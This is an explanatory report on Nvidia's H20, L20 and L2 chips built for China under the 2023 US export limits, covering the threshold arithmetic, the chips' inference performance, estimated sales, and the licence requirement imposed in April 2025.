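# Nvidia's H20, L20 and L2: the chips built for China under the 2023 US export limits

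## What did the 2023 rule limit, and how did the three chips fit under it?

The H20, L20 and L2 are AI chips that Nvidia, the dominant American designer of such chips, developed for sale in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis disclosed them on 9 November 2023, about three weeks after the United States tightened its limits on the chips that companies may sell there without a licence. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples and planned mass production within a month. Each chip falls just below one of the new limits. The H20 is the most capable of the three. It has about 15% of the computing power of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, but more and faster memory. The US government did not require a licence to sell the H20 in China until April 2025.

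### What an AI chip does

Most AI chips in data centres are graphics processing units, or GPUs. They began as processors for video games and suit AI because AI models mainly multiply large grids of numbers (matrices), and a GPU can do many multiplications at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern Nvidia GPU as containing dozens of near-identical processor blocks, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each block has general arithmetic units and, since 2017, "tensor cores", which multiply small matrices and add up the results. Makers quote the speed in trillions of operations per second, written TOPS or, for numbers with a fractional part, TFLOPS. A tensor core typically handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the speed depends on how many bits each number takes up.

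The memory outside the processor and the connection between chips also matter here. The memory holds the model. Expensive chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), placed in stacks beside the processor, while cheaper cards use the slower GDDR6. Nvidia's fast connection, NVLink, lets the chips in one server work together on a single model.

Companies use these chips for two jobs, training and inference. Training runs vast amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For a large model, this takes thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question. US officials wrote the rules mainly with training in mind.

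### The 2022 rule and the chips it produced

The first limits came in October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Under its rule, a chip bound for China needed a licence if it met two conditions together:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions;
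- its speed in TOPS, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Nvidia's A100, from 2020, was just over the second limit. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 bits gives a score of 4,992. The H100, from 2022, scored more than three times the limit.

The rule restricted a chip only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided it by reducing just the connection speed. It sold China the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the A100 and H100 with slower links. The A800's link ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs but AI mostly does not. According to *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), performance in real AI work stayed nearly identical, and Nvidia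 shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China.

### The 2023 tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route. The bureau had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It announced the new rule in mid-October 2023, with effect from 17 November, and extended it to many other countries so that chips would not reach China through them. It also dropped the connection test altogether, National Law Review noted. Two measures of computing power remained:

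TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and the formula includes the 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Data sheets already count both, so in practice TPP is the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

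Nvidia's data sheets often list a chip's "sparse" speed, but TPP uses only the ordinary "dense" speed, which is half as high. The sparse speed applies when at least two of every four values are zero, which lets the tensor cores skip part of the work. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) lists 16-bit speeds of 835 TFLOPS dense and 1,671 TFLOPS sparse for one version of the H100.

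Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. The bureau added it because buyers could otherwise get around a limit on single chips by connecting many smaller ones. An administration official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the two measures set a "bright line restriction". The rule is a little more complicated than that, because most of its thresholds combine the two measures.

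| Paragraph of the rule | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips bound for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | licence, with refusal presumed |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, with refusal presumed |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice to the bureau |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice to the bureau |

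Advance notice was a softer requirement than a licence. The seller told the bureau about the planned export, and officials had 25 days to object. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence whatever its density, so data-centre chips could use the notice route only below that level. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres could use the notice route if their TPP was 4,800 or more, and fell outside all four paragraphs if it was lower.

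What a designer may sell without either step depends on the size of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor. The thresholds imply the following:

- On a die smaller than 500 mm², TPP must stay under 1,600, because at 1,600 the density would already exceed 3.2.
- Between 500 and 750 mm², the ceiling is 3.2 times the area.
- Above 750 mm², it is 2,400. Going higher would take a density below 1.6 and therefore more than 1,500 mm² of silicon, nearly twice the area of the H100.

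### The sums for each chip

The H20's dense speed at 8 bits is 296 TFLOPS, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), which drew on Nvidia's specifications. That gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, or 98.7% of the 2,400 allowed. Dividing 2,368 by the 814 mm² area of the H100's die gives a performance density of 2.91. TweakTown reported 2.9, so Nvidia evidently counted the whole H100 die, including the parts the H20 doesn't use.

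The **L20** is usually listed at about 239 TFLOPS, which gives it a TPP of 1,912. Its AD102 die has an area of about 609 mm², so its density is about 3.14. The density limit of 3.2 constrained the chip, because it caps a die of that size at a TPP of roughly 1,949. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* explained the L20 as an adjustment to the 4,800 threshold, but its TPP is far below that.

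The **L2** delivers about 193 TFLOPS, which gives it a TPP of 1,544. That is under 1,600, so no density test applies. This matters because the L2's small die, around 295 mm², gives it a density above 5. The new rule had restricted an earlier small card, the L4, because of its density. This surprised Patel and colleagues, who thought the L4 was well below anything that even China hawks wanted to restrict.

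Patel and colleagues had concluded in October that Nvidia could not design another chip for China. They expected the density rule to push the company back to something like the V100 of 2017, and they thought the regulation made it useless to pad a chip with blank silicon. Sixteen days later they reported, "to our surprise", that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line". The definition of die area helps explain their mistake. It covers the full area of every logic die made with modern (non-planar) transistors, including any circuits that are switched off or slowed down. Nvidia could therefore take a very large die it already made and remove most of its speed, without adding blank silicon.

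### Specifications

| | H100 (SXM version) | H20 | L20 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Hopper | Hopper | Ada Lovelace | Ada Lovelace |
| Dense 8-bit speed | 1,979 TFLOPS | 296 TFLOPS | about 239 TFLOPS | about 193 TFLOPS |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 1,912 | 1,544 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 3.14 | about 5.2 |
| Memory | 80 GB HBM3 | 96 GB HBM3 | 48 GB GDDR6 | 24 GB GDDR6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | about 0.86 TB/s | about 0.3 TB/s |
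| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | none | none |
| Power | up to 700 W | 400 W | 275 W | no firm figure |

The H100 column comes from Nvidia's data sheet, with the sparse speed of 3,958 TFLOPS halved. The H20 column comes from press reports of Nvidia's specifications. The speeds and memory bandwidths of the L20 and L2, and the L2's memory size, are commonly quoted figures and somewhat less reliable than the H100's.

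Only the H20 uses Hopper, the design of the H100, although press coverage often treats all three chips as cut-down H100s. The L20 and L2 belong to Ada Lovelace, a separate family whose cards have GDDR6 memory and no NVLink. The H20 is also the only one that needs CoWoS, the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its HBM stacks and that was in short supply in 2023.

The other error concerns the H200, a later Hopper chip with more memory. In December 2025, TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200 at 13 times the computing performance of the H20, comparing 3,958 TFLOPS with 296. But 3,958 is the sparse figure, as in the H100's data sheet, and Nvidia footnotes it in the H200's specifications. The H20's 296 is dense. The H200's dense figure is 1,979 TFLOPS, half the sparse one, which is 6.7 times the H20's. The H100 has the same computing speed as the H200,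 so the same ratio applies to it.

### How Nvidia slowed the H20

Nvidia slowed the H20 by switching off some of its processor blocks, which is the simplest way to slow a GPU. In *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured an H20 block by block and found 78 blocks, compared with 132 in an H100.

Having fewer blocks accounts for less than half of the lost performance. With 78 blocks at the H100's normal rate, the H20 would still reach about 1,170 TFLOPS at 8 bits and a TPP of more than 9,300, almost four times the rule's limit. Each H100 block delivers about 15 TFLOPS at 8 bits, and each H20 block about 3.8, so Nvidia must also have cut the output of every remaining block to roughly a quarter.

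How it did so is less clear. Running the clock at a quarter of the speed would be enough, but that would also slow everything else in the block, and the chip would then probably be unable to make full use of its fast memory. A cap on the tensor cores alone seems more likely, since TPP is based on the chip's highest score, which on these chips comes from the tensor cores. Measurements by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this but do not prove it. In one attention routine, a standard step in running a language model, the H20's tensor cores ran at about 88% of their rated 16-bit peak and were still the bottleneck. Switching the routine to 8-bit numbers, which the tensor cores process twice as fast, cut its running time from 359 to 223 microseconds. The low rating therefore reflects a real limit on the chip's performance in use, whatever the mechanism.

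The 2023 rule dropped the limit on connection speed between chips, so the H20 kept the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, more than double the A800's speed. The rule also didn't limit memory size or speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out this omission because both are particularly relevant to AI. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 about a fifth more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100, and SemiAnalysis expected it to run language models over 20% faster. Later rules controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product, but not HBM already packaged with a processor.

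## Why can a chip with so little computing power run language models well?

When a language model generates an answer, the chip running it spends most of its time fetching the model from memory and very little time calculating. The H20 has fast memory and slow arithmetic, so it can generate answers slightly faster than an H100 when serving only a few users. It is several times slower than an H100 at processing long prompts, and it runs out of computing power much sooner when many users share it.

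### Prefill and decode

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing an answer takes two stages.

In the first stage, prefill, the chip reads the prompt. It has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can process them together. In each layer of the model, it loads a block of parameters (also called weights) and applies it to every token before loading the next block. The attention step then relates each token to the earlier ones. For this, the chip computes two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, and keeps them in memory as the "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them. Prefill ends when the chip produces the first token of the answer.

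The second stage, decode, produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip can't process them together. For every new token, the chip goes through all the layers, reading every weight and the whole KV cache. It can't keep the weights on the processor, because the H20's on-chip cache holds 60 MB and a large model takes up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. For a single user, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition before it needs the next weight.

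*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* found that the main matrix multiplications ran an H100's processor blocks at 73–97% of their peak rate in prefill, but at 6.5–12.7% in decode with up to eight requests at once.

Operators recover some of this idle capacity by batching, or decoding for many users at the same time. The chip then reads each weight once for the whole batch. Each user still has a separate KV cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data the chip has to read.

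### The ridge point

Whether memory or arithmetic sets the pace depends on how many operations the chip performs for each byte it reads. The dividing line is the chip's ridge point:

Ridge point = peak computing speed ÷ memory bandwidth

- H20: 296 trillion operations per second ÷ 4.0 trillion bytes per second = 74 operations per byte
- H100: 1,979 ÷ 3.35 = about 590 operations per byte

Work that needs fewer operations per byte than a chip's ridge point is limited by memory, so extra computing power won't speed it up. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts decode for a single user at roughly one to two operations per byte, far below the ridge point of either chip. At two operations per byte, the H20 needs only 8 TFLOPS to keep up with its memory, less than 3% of its computing power, while the H100 needs about 0.3%.

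### An example with 70 billion parameters

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. If it has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, for example, the weights take up 70 GB, which just fits on either chip. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. The figures below use peak speeds and count only the weights, not the KV cache or the attention step.

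| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the weights once | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| Ceiling for one user | 57 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s |
| Shortest time to read an 8,000-token prompt | 3.8 s | 0.6 s |
| Batch size at which computing becomes the limit | 37 | 295 |
| Ceiling for all users together | about 2,100 tokens/s | about 14,100 tokens/s |

Processing the prompt takes 8,000 × 140 billion operations, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. The chip applies each weight to thousands of tokens, so prefill is far above both ridge points and the H100 benefits fully from its greater computing power.

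Each request in a batch adds two operations per byte of weights, so the H20 reaches its ridge point of 74 operations per byte at 37 requests, and the H100 reaches its ridge point of 590 at 295 requests. Beyond 37 requests, the H20's total output stops growing while the H100's continues to rise, and the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 requests.

Long conversations change these limits because the chip must also read each user's KV cache. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, an 8,000-token conversation has a cache of about 1.3 GB at one byte per value. When the cache and the attention arithmetic are included, the H20 becomes compute-limited at a batch of about 80 requests, and the H100 overtakes it at about 140. Batches of that size need several chips.

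Memory capacity matters too. After loading the weights, a single H20 has 26 GB left, enough for about 19 such conversations, while a single H100 has 10 GB left, enough for about 7. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in memory. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* shows the H200 producing 79% more tokens per chip on a 70-billion-parameter model when each user gets 38 tokens per second. The H200's bandwidth is only about 43% higher, so its extra capacity probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

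### Is the H20 really 20% faster than the H100?

Patel and colleagues applied their 20% claim to language-model inference in general. Somala's *Ban the H20* makes a narrower claim of 20% more tokens per second at peak, and 25% less delay between tokens, at low batch sizes.

A lead of about 20% is plausible for decode in small batches, because the H20's bandwidth is 19% higher and, in the example, its ceiling for one user is higher by the same amount. But that would reduce the delay between tokens by 16%, so bandwidth alone doesn't explain the 25% figure.

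The H20's real lead is probably smaller than its bandwidth suggests. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) found that simple estimates based on peak speeds differed from measured decode times on the H100 by 35–47%. At small batches, fixed overhead, such as starting many short routines, takes up much of each step. Similar overhead on the H20 would reduce the benefit of its higher bandwidth.

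*Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, reports the only direct comparison available, but gives few details of the tests. With a 13-billion-parameter model handling 16 requests at once, the H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100, averaged over three combinations of prompt and answer length. The H20 took longer to produce the first token and then generated the rest faster. These results are about what the arithmetic predicts.

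Long prompts can cancel the H20's lead even for a single user. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the H20 starts its answer 3.2 seconds later and then gains 3.4 milliseconds per token, so it finishes first only if the answer is longer than about 950 tokens, or roughly an eighth of the prompt's length. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before answering would therefore finish sooner on the H20, while a model that summarises a long document in a paragraph would finish later.

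With large batches of short conversations, the claim is simply wrong. The H100's ceiling for all users together is 6.7 times the H20's.

### A larger model on 16 chips

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. They divide most of their parameters into "experts" and use only a few experts for each token. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) analyses such a model on 16 H20s. The model's dimensions follow those of DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

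This design suits the H20 in one respect. Different users' tokens need different experts, so with 64 requests the chips read about 87% of the experts at each step, but they do the arithmetic for only a few experts per token. Counting weights alone, computing power doesn't limit speed until there are about 670 requests, instead of 37. However, DeepSeek's form of attention needs a lot of arithmetic, and including it lowers that threshold to roughly 225 requests with 8,000-token conversations.

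Memory may run out before then, depending on how the operator divides the work. Liu compared two layouts:

- **Every chip works on every request.** DeepSeek's attention compresses the keys and values into a record that all parts of the attention step share. Splitting the attention work across chips therefore doesn't split the cache, and each chip needs a full copy. Memory fills up at about 70 requests.
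- **Each chip handles the attention for its own users.** Each cache then sits on one chip, while the experts remain spread over all 16. The limit rises to about 644 requests.

With the second layout, each chip needs its own copy of the parameters outside the experts, so the chips read more per step. They also spend longer exchanging data. For a single user, Liu's ceiling is about 205 tokens per second with the first layout and 85 with the second.

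These are all calculated bounds, not measured speeds. Liu measured communication delays on a real cluster but took the chips' speeds from data sheets, and had not yet tested the predicted decode times. By the same method, 16 H20s running at half their peak speed would need at least 256 milliseconds to read an 8,000-token prompt, compared with about 38 milliseconds for 16 H100s.

### Measured speeds

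The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group runs a similar DeepSeek model, R1, on the same number of H20s. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the deployment, a joint project with LMSYS, the research group behind the SGLang serving software. Ant runs prefill on individual servers of eight H20s and decode on separate pairs of such servers, with the second of Liu's layouts. With 4,096-token prompts, each server processes 16,500 tokens per second in prefill or generates 5,700 in decode.

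Ant offers three service levels, which trade speed for each user against total output:

| Service level | Requests per chip | Maximum time per token | Output per chip | Output per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferX Max | 12 | 30 ms | 423 tokens/s | 35 tokens/s |
| InferX Pro | 32 | 50 ms | 675 tokens/s | 21 tokens/s |
| InferX Base | 48 | 70 ms | 714 tokens/s | 15 tokens/s |

Going from 32 to 48 requests per chip adds 50% more users but only 6% more output. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both computing and communication. At 32 requests per chip, the 16 chips serve 512 requests, well beyond the point where Liu estimates that computing becomes the limit.

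The H100 does much better at this scale. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s, about 3.2 and 3.9 times the H20 figures. The comparison is rough because the H100 test used 2,000-token prompts and 12 servers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) cites somewhat lower decode results, 2,172 tokens per second per H100 and 2,325 per H800 with batches of 128. These are still about three times Ant's best result.

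In prefill, this gap is only half the 6.7-fold difference in peak speed. Assuming two operations per active parameter, Ant's H20s reached about 52% of their peak and the H100s about 24%. A low peak is easier to use fully, so the H20 is less far behind than the specifications suggest.

### Software for weak arithmetic units

Wasted computation that does little harm on an H100 can slow an H20 considerably. The Hopper instruction for multiplying matrices works on blocks of at least 64 rows. Decode often has fewer rows to process, so the software fills the rest of the block with padding. An H100 usually has enough spare computing power to handle the extra work.

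*FlashMLA-ETAP* (Dege, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses a severe case, in which eight H20s share DeepSeek-R1's attention step and each chip has only 16 rows of real work, so three quarters of every block is padding. This padding limits useful work to a quarter of the H20's 16-bit peak of 148 TFLOPS, or 37 TFLOPS. DeepSeek's own attention routine, FlashMLA, reached 32 TFLOPS, so the tensor cores were already nearly fully busy.

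Swapping the two sides of the multiplication solved this. The stored conversation, thousands of tokens long, then fills the 64-row side, and the 16 rows go on the other side, where the instruction accepts smaller sizes. Useful speed rose to 89 TFLOPS with a 64,000-token context, a gain of 2.78 times, compared with 1.44 times at 512 tokens. The effect on the whole model is smaller, because attention takes about 30% of a decode step in the paper's example with a 16,000-token context. At that share, the new routine would shorten the full step by about a sixth.

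Ant applied the same swap to other matrix multiplications and gained about 8% at batch sizes of two and four, but only 2% at larger ones. Doing the attention step with 8-bit numbers raised throughput by 16.9% at a batch size of 56. Overlapping communication with computing added another 8–10% at batch sizes of 20 to 56.

Speculative decoding uses idle computing power more directly. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. The checking requires extra arithmetic, and the H20 has little spare computing power once the batch grows. When Ant increased the number of predicted tokens, speed for a single request rose from 43 to 52 tokens per second, but output at a batch size of 32 fell from 675 to 554.

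Speculative decoding has since become much more effective for single users. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) tested a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a later version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory. On two servers, speculative decoding raised the speed for one user from about 38 tokens per second to between 148 and 174. A single server reached 271, compared with a reported 384 on the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip. The B300 has about 46 times this H20's peak computing power at the number formats used, but only 1.67 times its bandwidth. The single server had little memory left for conversations, so it could serve only one request with a context of a million tokens.

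### Would a different mix of parts be better value?

Wang and colleagues used their block-by-block measurements to build ForeSight, a model that predicts how fast software would run on a GPU with different parts. ForeSight's predictions of total running time were off by 2% on average when tested against a real H20 with varying numbers of blocks in use. They then compared how 180 variants of the H20 would run an 8-billion-parameter model handling 64 requests at once, each with 2,048 tokens of input and 2,048 of output.

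The H20 has more memory bandwidth than it can use when running language models. In variants with up to 102 processor blocks, reducing the HBM stacks from six to four cut the estimated manufacturing cost by 24–31% and lowered output by less than 2%. The best-value variant had 104 blocks, four stacks and a 10 MB on-chip cache, compared with the H20's 78 blocks, six stacks and 60 MB cache. ForeSight predicted that this variant would deliver 33% more output than the H20 at 25% lower cost, or 1.78 times the performance per dollar.

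This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, since 64 requests is above the H20's weights-only limit of 37. Fewer users would make the bandwidth more valuable. Four stacks would also hold only 64 GB, too little for the 70-billion-parameter model in the example. Nvidia couldn't have sold the best-value variant freely in China, because with 104 blocks at the H20's speed, its TPP would be about 3,160, above the limit of 2,400.

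### What the L20 and L2 are suited to

The smaller L20 and L2, unlike the H20, have a lot of computing power relative to their memory bandwidth. The speeds and bandwidths listed in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* give ridge points of about 277 operations per byte for the L20 and 643 for the L2, compared with 74 for the H20. The two smaller chips suit work that does a lot of arithmetic on each byte, and they are slow at decode.

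Prefill is one such job. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for using chips with GDDR memory for prefill and chips with HBM for decode. In its tests, an A100 processing 4,000-token prompts left about 97% of its memory bandwidth idle. The L20 has 81% of the H20's 8-bit computing speed, so it could process prompts nearly as fast as the H20 without expensive HBM. But it lacks NVLink, which makes it a poor choice for models spread over many chips.

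The L20 can also run a fairly large model by itself if speed isn't critical. Li (2026), in *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20*, compressed a 72-billion-parameter model to about four bits per parameter to fit it on one card. A single user got about 16.6 tokens per second. With 16 requests at once, total output rose to 127 tokens per second, but the slowest 5% of requests waited around 12 seconds or more for their first token. In a 24-hour run with ten requests at once, the card completed all 36,740 requests. Li recommends this setup for batch jobs and offline summaries, not for interactive chat.

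The L2 is for smaller jobs. An 8-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would fit in its 24 GB and generate at most about 37 tokens per second for one user. The L2 is closely modelled on the L4, which has the same memory size and bandwidth and which NVIDIA promotes in its data sheet for video processing and image generation. The L2 keeps about 80% of the L4's 8-bit speed, so it should suit much the same work.

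## How many were sold in China, and why did sales stop?

Nvidia probably sold about 1.3 to 1.4 million H20s in China, almost all of them between early 2024 and 9 April 2025. That total combines an analysts' estimate for 2024 with the revenue Nvidia reported for early 2025. Sales stopped because the US government began to require a licence. It granted some licences in August 2025, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth under those licences.

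### Slow sales, then a rush

Nvidia planned to launch the H20 in November 2023. Reuters reported that month that the company had delayed the launch until early 2024 because server makers were having trouble building the chip into their machines. By February 2024, according to Reuters, Chinese distributors were ordering it at $12,000 to $15,000 per card. Its main Chinese competitor, Huawei's Ascend 910B, cost about $17,000.

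The H20 sold slowly at first, despite its lower price. Reuters reported in May 2024 that supply exceeded demand and that some sellers were offering the H20 at more than 10% below the price of Huawei's 910B. The 910B's rated 16-bit speed was roughly twice the H20's, so buyers who wanted to train models had good reason to hesitate.

Demand rose later in the year as Chinese companies put more language models into service, since running models is what the H20 does best. It rose again after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In February, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, three of China's largest internet companies, had sharply increased their orders.

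### Where the figure of a million comes from

Nvidia has not published H20 sales for 2024. The widely quoted figure of a million chips comes from a SemiAnalysis forecast that the Financial Times cited in July 2024. The forecast was for more than a million H20s over the year at $12,000 to $13,000 each, or over $12 billion. SemiAnalysis generally builds such forecasts by following orders through the supply chain, so they track production more closely than final sales. Later press reports presented the figure as actual sales.

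The $12 billion figure is the number of chips multiplied by a price, so it isn't separate evidence of how many were sold. At $15,000 each, a million chips would have brought in $15 billion.

The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, the Financial Times reported that December. Omdia based its estimates on companies' disclosed capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain information. The two companies' combined total of about 460,000 is consistent with a national total of around a million, but this is only a loose check because Omdia counted other Nvidia models as well as the H20.

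Nvidia has published no sales figures for the L20 or L2, and no widely cited estimate separates them from its other products.

### Two figures for China revenue

Nvidia does report its total revenue from China, including Hong Kong. It was $10.3 billion in fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, which covers nearly the same months as calendar 2024, two very different figures circulate:

- **$17.1 billion** counts sales to customers with a billing address in China. It leaves out a Chinese company that pays through an office abroad.
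- **$25.0 billion** counts sales to direct customers with their headquarters in China, wherever they pay. Many direct customers are server makers, so this figure can include machines that end up in other countries.

Nvidia used to count its China revenue by customers' billing location, but later switched to counting by where customers are headquartered. The two methods give different totals for the same quarter. For the three months to 27 July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported $2.8 billion by billing location, while Nvidia later gave $4.0 billion by headquarters.

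Neither annual figure is H20 revenue. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in that July quarter, so the $4.0 billion came from other products. Nvidia also sells gaming cards, networking equipment and chips for cars.

The headquarters figures allow a rough check on SemiAnalysis's $12 billion estimate. They total $13.6 billion for the first half of fiscal 2026, which implies about $9.7 billion for the quarter to April 2025. The H20 brought in $4.6 billion that quarter, or 48% of the total. The same share of fiscal 2025's $25.0 billion would be $11.9 billion, close to the estimate. The H20's share was probably lower in early 2024, when the chip was selling badly, so the match may be partly luck.

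### The licence requirement of April 2025

In early April 2025, The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to export the chip to China.

The H20 was still below the 2023 thresholds for computing power, so the government based the requirement on bandwidth instead. According to Nvidia's annual report (2026), it covers the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The requirement applies to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in any of these countries.

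The US license requirement imposed on the H20 appears not to cover the L20 and L2. The L20 has about a fifth of the H20's memory bandwidth and the L2 less than a tenth, and neither has NVLink. The requirement's phrase "or combination thereof" leaves officials some room for interpretation, but both cards are far below the H20 in memory and interconnect bandwidth.

Nvidia (2025) set out the cost in its results for the quarter to 27 April:

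| | Amount |
|---|---|
| H20 sales before the requirement | $4.6 billion |
| Further H20 sales it could not ship that quarter | $2.5 billion |
| Charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion |
| H20 revenue it expected to lose the next quarter | about $8.0 billion |

The charge is a cost and the other amounts are revenue, so they shouldn't be added together. The three revenue figures come to $15.1 billion over two quarters, which makes the reported $16 billion of orders believable. At $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, $4.6 billion is roughly 310,000 to 380,000 chips. Adding those to the million chips for 2024 gives the total at the start of this section.

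The charge was so large because Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China and had few other buyers for it. The charge cut the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3% to 61.0%. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia reported selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. The sale allowed it to reverse $180 million of the earlier write-down, an amount that Fortune (2025) mistakenly described as the benefit to revenue.

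### What the executive pay plan reveals

Nvidia's board had anticipated the restriction. In March 2025, its compensation committee set revenue goals for executives' fiscal 2026 cash bonuses, which Nvidia (2026) later disclosed in its proxy statement to shareholders. The top goal was $190 billion, but it would fall automatically to $160 billion if the government placed further export controls on the H20 in the first half of the fiscal year. A similar clause lowered the top goal for operating income from $120 billion to $96 billion. Both reductions took effect in April.

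It is tempting to read the $30 billion difference as Nvidia's forecast of H20 sales for the year. The size is plausible, since $15.1 billion over two quarters is a pace of about $30 billion a year. But there are several problems with this reading:

- The $190 billion was a stretch goal, which the committee deliberately set well above the previous year's results. The two lower revenue goals, $100 billion and $130 billion, had no H20 adjustment at all.
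- The cut was the same whether the restriction came in April or in late July, although Nvidia would have sold far more H20s by late July.
- The cut in operating income was 80% of the cut in revenue. That is more than Nvidia's gross margin at the time, even before paying for research and administration. The committee may have been allowing for a write-off of unsold chips as well as lost sales.

The bonus plan is better evidence of the board's worries than of its sales forecast. A month before the requirement, directors thought new controls on this one chip were likely and costly enough to write into the bonus rules. The adjustment did not change what executives received, because fiscal 2026 revenue reached $215.9 billion, above even the original goal, and they earned the maximum.

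### Why the H20 did not come back

In mid-July 2025, about three months after the US government imposed the licence requirement, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences. The government granted the first ones, for sales to some of Nvidia's Chinese customers, in August.

US officials told Nvidia that, in return for the licences, the government expected 15% or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, according to the company's annual report. The government never published a regulation requiring the payment. On the August earnings call, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company had not yet shipped anything under the licences. She thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if "geopolitical issues" eased.

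Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said on the *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders "never materialized". Total revenue under the August licences was about $60 million, equivalent to only 4,000 to 5,000 chips at 2024 prices. A 15% share for the US government would have been about $9 million.

By then the obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. At the end of July, after members of the US Congress had proposed requiring chips to carry features such as location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden "backdoors" that would let outsiders monitor or disable it. Nvidia denied that it did. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government-related work. According to Nvidia's annual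 report, the Chinese government encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products, including those designed to comply with US rules.

China's antitrust regulator also put pressure on Nvidia. On 15 September it published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions China set when it approved the company's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. According to the finding, Nvidia broke them by selling Chinese customers products it had degraded to comply with US export controls.

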